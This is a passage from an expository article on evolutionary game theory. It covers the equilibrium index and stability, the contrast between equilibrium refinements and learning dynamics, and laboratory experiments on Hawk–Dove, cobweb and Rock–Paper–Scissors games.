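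However, the rule that makes such an equilibrium stable can be very strange. Suppose action 1 now earns 0.01 against action 2, action 2 earns 0.01 against action 3, and action 3 earns 0.01 against action 1. The even mixture is still an equilibrium. Du's construction adds movement at right angles to the direction in which payoffs rise fastest. This sideways movement doesn't lower anyone's payoff, and enough of it makes play spiral in to the equilibrium. In this game, it has to be about 115 times as large as the movement towards higher payoffs. It is hard to see why a population would behave like that, so learnability is more useful for ruling out equilibria than for supporting those that are learnable.

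Hofbauer also conjectured that every game with only regular equilibria has at least one learnable equilibrium. Du's theorem implies this for almost every symmetric game with a single population, since at least one equilibrium must have index +1. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020) describe the general question as open in *On Sustainable Equilibria*.

### McLennan's index +1 principle

McLennan argues that economists should treat only equilibria with index +1 as empirically relevant. This index +1 principle combines two claims about isolated equilibria:

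- If no natural adjustment process makes an equilibrium stable, it won't be a self-reproducing outcome, one that people expect and then bring about time after time.
- If some natural process does make it stable, its index is +1.

Demichelis and Ritzberger's theorem establishes the second claim for games, where the natural processes are those the theorem covers. McLennan proves a similar theorem for competitive markets in which prices broadly follow excess demand. The first claim is a hypothesis about behaviour that evidence could refute, so McLennan presents the principle as a guide to what we should usually expect and allows for exceptions.

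The principle is attractive partly because minor details of a model don't affect it. Adding a dominated action can change where the logit branch leads, but it never changes an equilibrium's index. McLennan also shows that the index carries over from a simple game to a more complicated game that the simple one approximates well. If one equilibrium of the simple game corresponds to several equilibria of the complicated game, their indices sum to its index.

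### Would clever players exploit the adjustment process?

One objection is that players who understood an adjustment process would exploit it instead of following it. For example, a Cournot firm that knows its rivals are about to cut output should respond to their lower future output rather than their current output. If every firm does this, the process is no longer the one the theorist studied.

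McLennan accepts this objection to any particular process. Players who fully understood a process would want to follow it only if it reached equilibrium immediately. Every model of gradual adjustment therefore assumes some limit on rationality, and neither the players nor the theorist can know the process precisely. McLennan concludes that reliable predictions must come from properties shared by many processes, such as the index.

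This reply is convincing only if clever players stay within the class of natural processes, and they might not. Someone who anticipates the others' next moves may accept a lower payoff against their current ones. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who use memory or forecasts but don't know one another's payoffs. They prove that for every regular equilibrium in which all players mix over all their actions, including those with index −1, some set of these learning rules leads to it from nearby states.

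However, reaching an index −1 equilibrium requires an unusual learning rule. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in a two-action coordination game, the mixed equilibrium can be stable only if at least one player's learning rule is unstable on its own. For example, that player might keep a running forecast that grows without limit even when payoffs are constant.

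The determinant test explains why. Memories and forecasts add rows and columns to the matrix that governs small displacements. In these models, once payoffs are constant and the memories and forecasts have settled down, they have no effect on play. The determinant of the whole system is therefore the determinant for ordinary play multiplied by a second determinant for the memories and forecasts. If these would settle down by themselves, the second determinant has the sign that stability requires, so the equilibrium can be stable only if the first does too. This means the index must be +1, as it must for simpler players.

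The index therefore rules out the same regular mixed equilibria when players forecast, provided that their forecasts settle down when payoffs do. Forecasting can help players reach equilibria with index +1. Toonsi and Shamma cite earlier work in which players who anticipate changes reach the mixed equilibrium of a game that Hart and Mas-Colell had used to show that simpler rules fail. That equilibrium is the game's only one, so it has index +1. But Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games in which any rules that make one game's mixed equilibrium stable make the other's unstable, so no single set of rules works for every game.

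### Equilibria that can become unique

The index also has an interpretation that doesn't involve adjustment. In 1997 Roger Myerson proposed analysing most games as familiar ones, in which players know how others in their society have played before. He called an equilibrium sustainable if it could become the norm in some society. Hofbauer made this precise by assuming that a game's only equilibrium is sustainable, and that strategies which are inferior replies to an equilibrium don't affect whether that equilibrium is sustainable.

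Govindan and colleagues proved that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when we can make it the only equilibrium by adding finitely many strategies that are inferior replies to it. All-Stag is an easy example. Add a new action to the stag hunt, with these payoffs:

| Own action | Against Stag | Against Hare | Against the new action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 | −2 |
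| New action | 3.5 | 4 | −1 |

At all-Stag the new action earns 3.5, less than Stag's 4, so it is an inferior reply. But it always earns more than Hare, so nobody hunts hare. Stag then always earns more than the new action, which leaves all-Stag as the only equilibrium. Adding a different action makes all-Hare the only equilibrium, so we can't use sustainability to choose between them.

Additions of this kind cannot make the tipping point at 3/4 the game's only equilibrium, because they leave its index at −1 and a unique equilibrium must have index +1. The same reasoning proves one direction of the theorem.

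The other direction is harder to prove. If an equilibrium has index +1, the indices of all the others sum to zero. A theorem in topology then lets us alter the fixed-point map away from that equilibrium until no other fixed point remains. Govindan and colleagues then add strategies with payoffs chosen so that every equilibrium of the enlarged game corresponds to a fixed point of the altered map.

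The even mixture in the three-action coordination game is unstable, but it is sustainable because adding three suitable strategies for one player makes it the only equilibrium. Being the only equilibrium of some larger game therefore does not guarantee that play will return to it after a disturbance, in either game.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium with index +1?

Calculating the index of a known regular equilibrium is easy, even in a large two-player game, but finding an equilibrium with index +1 may be much harder. In September 2026 Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding one is PPADS-complete for two-player games with no coincidences among the payoffs.

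PPADS is a class of search problems that resemble following a path through an enormous maze. Every point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. A computer can quickly find the neighbours of any point, but there are far too many points to list. The task is to find the end of any path, given the start of one. Following the arrows from that start always works, but it may take a huge number of steps.

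In the corresponding maze for a two-player game, paths start at equilibria with index −1 and end at equilibria with index +1, except that one path starts at an artificial point that isn't an equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for computing equilibria, starts there and follows the path to an equilibrium with index +1.

"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. A fast method for finding index +1 equilibria in every such game would solve every problem in PPADS quickly, and no such method is known. Finding an equilibrium of either index belongs to a related class, PPAD, where the start of another path is also an acceptable answer. Requiring index +1 can't make the search easier, but whether the requirement makes it harder is an open question. Sustainable equilibria are the ones with index +1, so finding one is also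 PPADS-complete.

The result concerns the worst cases among large games. In a small game like the stag hunt, anyone can find all three equilibria by hand. But the result still limits adjustment rules. If a computer could efficiently simulate a rule that quickly led play to an index +1 equilibrium in every large two-player game, the simulation would be a fast method for solving every problem in PPADS. Unless such a method exists, every rule that a computer can simulate efficiently must be slow in some games or fail to reach an index +1 equilibrium in them.

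## Do dynamic stability and equilibrium refinements pick the same equilibria?

Adjustment moves play away from a regular equilibrium with index −1. A refinement keeps the equilibria that have a nearby equilibrium when the game changes slightly, so it may select different equilibria than a test of dynamic stability does.

### What each refinement alters

A small example separates four of the best-known refinements. Player 1's payoff doesn't depend on player 2's action:

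| Player 1's action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns from Left | Player 2 earns from Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 always does best with Top, and player 2 is indifferent when player 1 plays Top. Every state in which player 1 plays Top is therefore an equilibrium.

- Trembling-hand perfection (Selten, 1975) adds small mistakes. An equilibrium passes if its strategies are best replies to some sequence of states that approaches it and in which every action has positive probability. Player 2 prefers Left if Middle is the likelier mistake, prefers Right if Bottom is, and is indifferent if they are equally likely. All the equilibria pass.
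- Proper equilibrium (Myerson, 1978) also needs only one suitable sequence of mistakes, but costlier mistakes must be far rarer than cheaper ones. Bottom costs player 1 more than Middle does, so only Left passes.
- Essential equilibrium (Wu and Jiang, 1962) alters the payoffs, and every small enough alteration must leave an equilibrium nearby. No single equilibrium passes here. A tiny bonus for Right leaves only Right, and a tiny bonus for Left leaves only Left.
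- Strategic stability (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) returns to mistakes but requires survival under every small combination of them. No single equilibrium passes, so the definition applies to sets. A strategically stable set is a smallest closed set that always has an equilibrium of the altered game close to it. Here it consists of Left and Right, each paired with Top.

### Refinements and the stag hunt

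Strict equilibria survive every established refinement, so these four rule out neither all-Stag nor all-Hare. At all-Stag, Stag remains the best reply as long as the partner hunts hare by mistake less than a quarter of the time. It also remains the best reply if every payoff changes by less than 0.5. All-Hare can withstand more frequent mistakes and larger payoff changes.

The four refinements don't even reject the tipping point. When both hunters play Stag with probability 3/4, each action already has positive probability, so requiring a few mistakes changes nothing. A small change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium only slightly. If a hare is worth 3.1 instead of 3, the equilibrium probability of Stag rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

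According to Du, perfect, proper and strategically stable equilibrium rule out no equilibria in almost every game given by a table of payoffs. In those games dynamic stability is the stricter test. Refinements matter more when players move in turn, because many strategies then lead to the same ending and so to the same payoffs. These ties produce whole components of equilibria.

### Where the two approaches agree

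Dynamic stability and equilibrium refinements agree mainly about sets of states. Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*, studied sets called faces. A face consists of every state in which each player uses only actions from a given list. A strict equilibrium is a face with one action on each player's list, and the set of all states is also a face.

They showed that a face is asymptotically stable under every rule in a class that includes the replicator dynamic exactly when it is closed under better replies. This means that no action outside the face does at least as well for a player as that player's current strategy in the face. They also proved that every such face contains an essential component of equilibria, one that survives all small payoff changes, and therefore contains a strategically stable set. Swinkels (1992), in *Evolution and Strategic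 Stability*, had already found a simple condition, natural in evolutionary settings, that guarantees a strategically stable subset.

Demichelis and Ritzberger drew a similar conclusion from their index theorem. If a component is asymptotically stable under one of the rules they cover and has a nonzero Euler characteristic, it contains a strategically stable set. An isolated equilibrium that is asymptotically stable under such a rule is therefore also strategically stable.

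The result for faces extends to other kinds of learning. In *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) consider players who keep a running score of how well each action has done and play high-scoring actions more often. A face is stable and attracting under this kind of learning if and only if it is closed under better replies, even when players observe only their own payoffs. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) establishes a matching equivalence for learning with persistent noise.

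A stable face contains equilibria that pass strong refinements, but play inside the face need not converge to them. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the only face closed under better replies is the whole game. The game's only equilibrium passes all four refinements, but play cycles away from it when a loss subtracts more than a win adds.

### An ultimatum that learning can sustain

The best-known conflict concerns games with successive moves. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, work through a small bargaining game. A proposer makes either a high offer, which the responder always accepts, or a low offer, which the responder can accept or refuse. The proposer's payoff comes first:

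| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Backward induction solves the game starting from its last move. A responder who faces a low offer gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so they accept. A proposer who foresees this makes the low offer. These strategies form a strict equilibrium.

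There is also a line of equilibria in which all proposers make the high offer and at least a third of responders would refuse a low one. A low offer then earns at most 3 × 2/3 = 2, so proposers gain nothing by making it. All the refinements above rule out this line, because if there is any chance of a low offer by mistake, responders do strictly better by accepting it. Once all responders would accept, proposers should offer less.

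Learning can nevertheless end there. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept low ones. The replicator dynamic is

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The factor 1 − x in the second equation is the share of low offers. Responders learn to accept low offers only by receiving them, so this learning stops as low offers disappear. If half the proposers start with high offers and 30% of responders would accept low ones, x rises to 1 while y rises only to about 0.50. If both shares start at one half, the share of high offers first rises to 59%, but by then two thirds of responders accept low offers, and all proposers end up making low offers.

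In general, y²(1 − y)/x stays constant along each path. It follows that exactly a third of all starting states lead to high offers.

The line isn't asymptotically stable as a whole, because play that starts near its upper end, at y = 2/3, can escape. This agrees with the index theorem, since the line has index 0 and Euler characteristic 1. Below the upper end, play stays nearby after a small displacement but may not return to the same point. A steady trickle of low offers could therefore raise acceptance along the line until it passes 2/3.

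Gale and colleagues tested this by adding noise. In each population a small share of players confuse the game with another and choose each action half the time. Confused proposers make low offers, which teach responders to accept. Confused responders pull the acceptance rate back towards one half. When both shares are small, these forces balance at

(responders' noise)/(proposers' noise) = y(1 − y)/((2 − 3y)(2y − 1))

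Between y = 1/2 and y = 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, no balance is possible and play goes to the backward-induction equilibrium. If they are ten times as noisy, there is a stable state in which almost every offer is high and about 47% of responders would refuse a low one. This holds however small both noise levels are, as long as their ratio stays the same.

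Responders might be noisier than proposers because they have less reason to pay attention. In that stable state, a proposer who makes a low offer loses about 0.4 on average, while a responder who is ready to refuse one loses almost nothing, because low offers are rare. Gale and colleagues therefore assume that noise falls as the stakes rise. They point out that this resembles proper equilibrium, in which mistakes that lose a player more are rarer, yet here it sustains behaviour that proper equilibrium rejects.

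Gale and colleagues also simulated a game with a pie of 40 units and offers from 1 to 40, starting with every strategy equally common. Proposers settled on an offer of 9 when responders were at least ten times as noisy as proposers, and on 7 when the two populations were equally noisy. They settled on 1, the backward-induction offer, only when proposers were much noisier than responders or responders made no errors. The researchers warn against taking the exact offers seriously, because other kinds of noise lead to different ones.

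The result also depends on the payoffs and the adjustment rule. If an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, a low offer would earn 2.5 on average when half the responders accept it, and this noise could no longer sustain high offers. Under the best-response dynamic, every responder who revises chooses to accept low offers as long as some proposers make them. Play then reaches the backward-induction equilibrium from every state where both offers are in use.

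### Strategically stable, but dynamically unstable

In the ultimatum example, learning can sustain behaviour that refinements reject. The opposite conflict occurs in a minimal diversity game studied in *Where Strategic and Evolutionary Stability Depart* (Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2016). Every player earns 1 unless all choose the same action, in which case all earn 0.

Take three players and two actions, a and b. There are two kinds of equilibrium:

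- All three players mix evenly. They match a quarter of the time, so each earns 3/4 on average.
- One player chooses a for certain, another chooses b for certain, and the third does anything. Everyone earns 1. These equilibria form a closed loop of six edges.

The even mixture satisfies every refinement described above. For example, adding 0.02 to player 1's payoff for choosing a only moves the equilibrium to one where player 1 chooses a with probability 0.49 and the others choose it with probability 0.51.

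But play moves away from it. If player 1's probability of choosing a rises to 0.6 and player 2's falls to 0.4, the payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.76. Since all the players receive this same payoff, it can't fall again unless someone moves against their own interest. Under the replicator dynamic, play goes to the loop unless all three players start with the same probability of choosing a.

The loop is asymptotically stable, and everyone prefers it to the even mixture, but it can fail the essentiality test that the even mixture passes. Suppose player 1 gets a tiny bonus for matching player 2, player 2 for matching player 3, and player 3 for matching player 1. At (a, a, b), player 2 now gains by switching to b. Player 3 then gains by switching to a, then player 1 by switching to b, and so on around the loop. However small the bonus, the even mixture is the only equilibrium left, so there is none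 on or near the loop.

A refinement that requires survival under all payoff changes therefore keeps the even mixture and discards the loop. The players, however, would leave the even mixture and keep circulating near the loop, where each earns close to 1.

The loop fails because its Euler characteristic, and therefore its index, is 0, which is the case that Demichelis and Ritzberger's result excludes. As McLennan explains, the loop still contains sets that are strategically stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's original sense. If the only change to the game is that players make mistakes, they still have a common interest, so some equilibrium near the loop always gives them the highest shared payoff the mistakes allow. But the loop fails the stronger version of strategic stability that Jean-François Mertens later proposed.

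With four players, the efficient equilibria form a sphere instead of a loop. The sphere has index 2 and passes Mertens's test. The even mixture now has index −1 but still passes the refinements. Adding a player thus changes whether the efficient equilibria are strategically stable, although they attract play in both games.

This conflict doesn't depend on inattentive players or on a particular learning rule. A refinement requires only that the altered game have an equilibrium nearby, not that people who were slightly away from that equilibrium would want to move towards it.

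### Choosing carefully between best replies

In *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013) tried to bring the two approaches closer by changing how players break ties. Consider a game in which both players earn 0 if player 1 chooses Bottom and player 2 chooses Left, and both earn 1 otherwise. Top and Right are never worse than the alternatives, so they are the natural prediction. But every state in which player 1 plays Top or player 2 plays Right is an equilibrium.

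Under the replicator dynamic, play can stop at many of these equilibria. For example, if 30% of player 1's population starts with Top and 60% of player 2's starts with Right, the ratio between these shares stays the same, and play stops when they reach 50% and 100%. The best-response dynamic leads from any mixed starting state to Top and Right, but that equilibrium isn't stable by itself. Once all of player 2's population plays Right, Bottom ties with Top, so player 1's population can drift towards Bottom under the ordinary definition of a best reply.

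A refined best reply excludes this drift because players adopt an action only if it is the unique best reply in some states arbitrarily close to the current one. Bottom is never a unique best reply, so nobody adopts it, and Top and Right becomes asymptotically stable. Balkenborg and colleagues suggest that players could behave this way if they have slightly different beliefs about current play, all close to the truth. Hardly anyone would then believe that two actions tie exactly.

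They use refined best replies to find smaller stable faces. The three main kinds of closed set are nested:

1. Sets closed under better replies, which Ritzberger and Weibull used, are the largest.
2. Each of them contains a set closed under best replies. Economists call these CURB sets, for "closed under rational behavior".
3. Each CURB set contains a set closed under refined best replies, which may be smaller still.

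The smallest CURB set and the smallest set closed under better replies differ if we add a third action to matching pennies. Suppose winning gives 4, losing gives 0, and the new action always gives 1. An even mixture of heads and tails always gives 2, so the new action is never a best reply, and the smallest CURB set excludes it. But a player who is losing would get more from the new action, so the smallest set closed under better replies includes it. Players who imitate anything that beats their current result may adopt it for a while.

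In the ultimatum example, refusing a low offer is never a unique best reply, so no responder adopts it. Refined best replies then lead to the backward-induction equilibrium from every starting state. This removes the first conflict by assuming that responders are careful even when almost nothing is at stake, an assumption Gale and colleagues doubt.

Refined best replies don't remove the second conflict. In the minimal diversity game, both actions are unique best replies in many states, so play still leaves the even mixture. The smallest set closed under refined best replies is the whole game, so it rules nothing out. Balkenborg and colleagues also show that some strategically stable equilibria in other games are not fixed points of the refined best-reply map.

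Myerson and Weibull (2012), in *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria*, start from social conventions instead. A block of actions is tenable if nobody wants to use an action outside it when others are likely to act conventionally and rationally within it. An equilibrium is settled if it uses only actions from a smallest such block. In the stag hunt, this requirement keeps the all-Stag and all-Hare equilibria and rules out the mixed one, as dynamic stability does.

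### Axioms for rational selection

Kohlberg and Mertens thought that refinements should follow from principles of rational choice instead of from a list of plausible disturbances. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, carry out much of this programme for games that players play as a sequence of moves. They impose three axioms on any method that selects closed, connected sets of equilibria:

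- Each selected set must contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players at every move choose the best continuation while allowing for small mistakes by others, but not for their own later mistakes.
- Adding dominated strategies that are strategically irrelevant must not change the selection.
- Adding players whose choices are strategically irrelevant must not change it either.

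They prove that, for almost all payoffs, any method that satisfies these axioms selects sets containing strategically stable sets in Mertens's sense. The theorem covers any finite number of players, while their earlier work covered only two.

Govindan and Wilson count an added strategy as irrelevant only if players' beliefs and rankings in the larger game correspond to those in the original. The example with Top, Middle and Bottom shows why they need this condition. Player 1 would never choose Middle or Bottom on purpose, but player 2 has a reason to prefer Left or Right only because player 1 might play Middle or Bottom by mistake. If the original game had only Top, adding Middle would favour Left and adding Bottom would favour Right.

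With a broader definition of irrelevance, the axioms lead instead to components with a nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson prefer strategic stability, because components with a nonzero index can include equilibria in dominated strategies. For dynamics, the more serious problem is that an index of −1 qualifies as well as an index of +1. The tipping point in the stag hunt has index −1, so it meets this rationality criterion even though no natural adjustment process leads back to it.

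### Reasoning or experience

Refinements concern what rational players could believe about one another, while dynamic tests concern which equilibria adjustment would sustain. The case for refinements is strongest when people play an unfamiliar game once, because they have no past play to adjust to. In the ultimatum example, a responder who understands the game and cares only about money has no reason to refuse a low offer. Refinements also don't require a learning rule or a ratio of noise levels, either of which can determine the outcome in that example.

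Gale and colleagues reply that observed behaviour almost always results from trial and error. They also object to requiring an equilibrium to survive every conceivable disturbance, because a population has no reason to be adapted to disturbances it has rarely met. McLennan likewise considers dynamic stability a less speculative basis for selecting equilibria than intuitions about rationality.

For the even mixture in the minimal diversity game, the argument from dynamic stability seems stronger. Players have no reason to return to an equilibrium that they all gain by leaving, even if it passes a refinement. The ultimatum example is less settled, because refusals persist only while responders rarely meet low offers. Gale and colleagues expect random shocks to bring play to the backward-induction equilibrium eventually, but probably too late to matter in a laboratory. An experimenter could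 speed this up by having a computer make low offers regularly. Responders would then lose money by refusing often enough to learn to accept, and if the model is right, high offers should fall sharply.

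## Do people in experiments end up at the stable equilibria?

Experimenters test a stability theory by designing a game in which its predictions differ from those of a rival theory and paying people according to how well they do. Most sessions last an hour or two, so they show how people adjust over several dozen rounds or a few minutes of continuous play.

### Large steps or small steps

An equilibrium with a reply slope below −1 is unstable if everyone jumps to the best reply, but stable if they move towards it in small enough steps. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1994), in *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior*, compared these two kinds of adjustment in a game where which equilibrium is stable depends on how players adjust. Under the myopic rule, players give their best reply to what others have just done, while under the inertial rule they adjust only gradually.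 The inertial rule predicted more accurately which equilibria the subjects reached.

Full jumps also predicted badly in the cobweb market studied in *Adaptive versus eductive learning* (Bao and Duffy, 2016), which compared learning from past prices with reasoning about other people. The 176 subjects forecast the price in each of 50 periods. The price was 60 + α × (average forecast), plus a small random shock. Subjects knew this formula and earned more the closer their own forecast was to the price. Of the 94 markets, 53 had one forecaster and 41 had three.

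Adaptive learning predicts convergence at every α in the experiment. Eductive stability, which requires that people can deduce the equilibrium, depends on how strongly each forecaster should respond to the others. Each of the three forecasts makes up a third of the average, so if two forecasters raise theirs by one unit each, the third's most accurate forecast changes by 2α/(3 − α). Reasoning leads to the equilibrium only if this change is above −1, which requires α to be above −3.

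| α | Equilibrium price | Reply slope | Three-person markets that converged | Average periods needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 40 | −0.29 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 |
| −0.9 | 31.6 | −0.46 | 10 of 10 | 7.1 |
| −2 | 20 | −0.80 | 11 of 11 | 17.3 |
| −4 | 12 | −1.14 | 4 of 10 | 40.9 |

A market counts as converged once the average forecast comes within 3 of the equilibrium price and stays there. The last column counts markets that never converged as taking 51 periods.

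At α = −2, all 11 markets converged, even though the price would have alternated between 0 and 60 forever if people had expected the last price to continue. At α = −4, six of the ten markets failed to converge, as eductive stability would suggest. Slow learning probably does not explain these failures. If all three people forecast 30 at first and then always forecast the average of past prices, the first five prices without the random shocks would be 0, 60, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 12, so every forecast from the sixth period on would be correct.

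Participants had difficulty predicting other people, not doing the arithmetic. When one person made the only forecast, all 14 markets with α = −4 converged, in 5.5 periods on average.

Eductive theory did worse on timing. It predicts convergence in the first period, but only 5 of the 31 three-person markets with α of −2 or above did so. A simulated adaptive learner also fitted the forecasts better on average than eductive theory in every treatment where both theories make a prediction. Bao and Duffy could classify most subjects as either adaptive or eductive learners, in roughly equal numbers. Although adaptive learning described the path of these markets better, eductive stability better indicated which ones would settle.

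### Hawk–Dove with one population or two

In Hawk–Dove, theory predicts that the mixed equilibrium is stable when everyone meets everyone, and unstable when people are split into two groups and each person meets only members of the other group. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this in eight sessions, seven with 12 people and one with 10. Two Hawks earned 0 each, two Doves earned 9 each, and a Hawk who met a Dove earned 15 while the Dove earned 3. With these payoffs, two thirds of people play Hawk at the mixed equilibrium.

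Each session had 20 two-minute periods, ten with each kind of matching. Subjects could switch actions whenever they liked and immediately saw the effect on their earnings. Nobody told them which kind of matching was in force.

| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted share playing Hawk | 67% | 50% |
| Observed share playing Hawk | 69% | 58% |
| Predicted gap between the groups | 21 points, by chance | 100 points |
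| Observed gap between the groups | 23 points | 60 points |

The same people, playing for the same payoffs, stayed near the mixed equilibrium under one kind of matching and moved away from it under the other. They moved away even though the new equilibrium pays one group five times as much as the other. The groups had not fully separated when the periods ended, but the gap between them was still growing.

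The experiment also tested basins of attraction, because the computer assigned everyone a random action at the start of each period. If one group starts above two thirds Hawk and the other below, every rule that moves people towards the better action leads to the same equilibrium. Play returned to the previous period's equilibrium in 17 of 19 cases when such a start favoured it, but in only 9 of 20 when the start favoured the other equilibrium.

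From other starting points, the prediction depends on the rule. Under the replicator dynamic, the group that starts with more Hawks becomes the Hawk group. Play returned to the previous equilibrium in 6 of 8 cases when the replicator dynamic favoured it and in 10 of 11 when it didn't, so there was no detectable sign that play followed the dynamic. The samples are small, but starting points seem to have mattered where many rules agree, and otherwise people seem to have usually returned to the previous equilibrium.

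Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, kept the same payoffs but mixed the two kinds of matching, giving weight κ to encounters with the other group and 1 − κ to encounters within one's own. Suppose one group's Hawk share rises by e and the other's falls by e. The share of Hawks that the first group meets then rises by (1 − 2κ)e. If κ is below 1/2, the group meets more Hawks, so playing Hawk becomes less profitable for it and the gap between the groups closes. If κ is above 1/2, the group meets fewer Hawks and the gap widens.

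When κ is above 2/3, the groups should separate completely. When κ is between 1/2 and 2/3, one group should play only Hawk while the other mixes. At κ = 0.6, the mixing group should play Hawk one sixth of the time, because its members then face Hawk with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3 and are indifferent between the two strategies.

In each of six sessions, 24 people played six 210-second periods, one for each value of κ. The table shows the gap between the two groups' Hawk shares over the last minute.

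| κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | Between 0 and 0.13 in every session |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | Between 0.70 and 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the sixth |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The groups separated roughly where theory predicts, but just above the threshold they separated less than predicted. When they mixed, they played Hawk somewhat less than the predicted two thirds of the time. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, show that noisy best replies predict both deviations. Noise moves the Hawk share from two thirds towards one half and makes separation less extreme.

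Noise can also explain why sessions differed so much at κ = 0.6. With a logit reply, a gap between the groups grows only if (2κ − 1) times the steepness of the reply is above 1. For these payoffs, this requires a noise level η below about 0.4 at κ = 0.6, 1.3 at κ = 0.8 and 2.2 at κ = 1. Modest differences in how carefully people play could therefore decide whether a session separates at κ = 0.6, but would matter much less at κ = 1.

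At κ = 1, the Hawk groups played Hawk more than 99% of the time in five of six sessions, while several Dove groups still played Hawk nearly 20% of the time. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some people in the Dove groups, which earned less, were holding out for the other equilibrium. Logit mistakes would produce the same asymmetry, because a Dove who switches loses 3 and a Hawk who switches loses 6. But logit noise doesn't explain why the one-population groups in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues ended slightly above two thirds Hawk, because it predicts a share below two thirds.

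In a later study, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) ran 48 variants of such partly mixed games. The results largely confirmed the theory, again with some systematic deviations. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, used control theory to alter the dynamics of a game. This changed which equilibrium people selected. The long-run distribution of play, its cycles and its speed of convergence were consistent with evolutionary theory.

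In earlier experiments with separate rounds, people reached the stable equilibria much less often. Oprea and colleagues describe one by Friedman in which, with two populations, play stayed within two players of the unstable mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of a predicted pure equilibrium in only 14%. An unstable equilibrium can look stable if the experiment ends too soon, and people in Friedman's experiment played each game for only 10 to 16 rounds.

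### Cycles in Rock–Paper–Scissors

When a game's only equilibrium is unstable, theory predicts that play will keep cycling. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) tested this in 11 sessions of eight people, who each played 25 three-minute periods. The experiment used three games with the same equilibrium: a quarter Rock, a quarter Paper and half Scissors, which earns 48 points on average.

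In the stable game, a win raises a player's payoff above the tie payoff by five times as much as a loss lowers it, so cycles should die out. The ratio is reversed in the two unstable games, so cycles there should approach the Shapley triangle. The unstable games differ in which action beats which, so their cycles should run in opposite directions.

The directions were as predicted. When people could adjust continuously but slowly, play typically went round about ten times or more in a period. Cycles were larger in the unstable games than in the stable one, but two results went against the theory:

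- Cycles in the stable game didn't die out when people adjusted continuously. They usually shrank from one period to the next, but even in later periods play remained about 0.10 from equilibrium.
- Cycles in the unstable games were smaller than the Shapley triangle in every treatment.

The first result may come from the size of people's adjustments, because large enough steps can sustain a cycle even around an equilibrium that gradual adjustment would reach. Noisy replies can explain the second, since noise keeps play closer to the centre.

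The TASP, which is the average over the Shapley triangle, predicted average play fairly well. In four of the five unstable treatments, the observed frequencies were closer to it than to the Nash equilibrium. The exception was one of the two games with slow adjustment, where people played Scissors 49% of the time, compared with 50% in the Nash equilibrium and 45% in the TASP. Average earnings were between 48.8 and 50.7 in the unstable treatments, where the TASP predicts 51.1, and between 47.6 and 48.0 in the stable ones. Nash equilibrium predicts 48 for all the games.

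The two predictions differ much more in the unstable version of the game with the extra action Dumb. People would play Dumb half the time in Nash equilibrium but never in the TASP. Cason and colleagues tested the stable and unstable versions in 2010, in 12 sessions of 12 people who met in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. Each version had a low-pay treatment and another that paid two and a half times as much per point.

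People played Dumb less often in the unstable game with high pay than in the other three treatments, and their play there was further from Nash equilibrium. But the frequency of Dumb was still well above zero. Neither Nash equilibrium nor the usual quantal response equilibrium can explain why play differed between the stable and unstable games, because each predicts the same play in both games at any given level of pay.

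With noisy learning, stability can depend on how much people are paid. Under a logit reply, the mixed equilibrium of the unstable game becomes unstable only when the noise level η is below about 6 points. Raising the pay per point by a factor of 2.5 has the same effect as dividing η by 2.5. If η was above 6 at low pay and below 6 at high pay, only the high-pay treatment should show instability. Noise also keeps the cycle away from the edges, so Dumb should never disappear entirely.

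These experiments found no cycles, unlike the later ones with continuous play. Cason and colleagues describe a similar result from Hoffman and others, who saw no cycles in 30 sessions in which eight people played 100 rounds of Rock–Paper–Scissors. Average play was close to equilibrium. The game with the clearly unstable equilibrium was the only one in which play was further from equilibrium than chance would produce.

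### An unstable equilibrium that people stayed close to

The usual criteria classify equilibria as stable or unstable but don't measure how unstable they are. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found a case where the degree of instability matters. Ten attackers chose which of two targets to attack, and ten defenders chose which to defend. Attackers wanted to hit the undefended target, and defenders wanted to protect the one under attack. People also earned more if others in their own group chose the same target.

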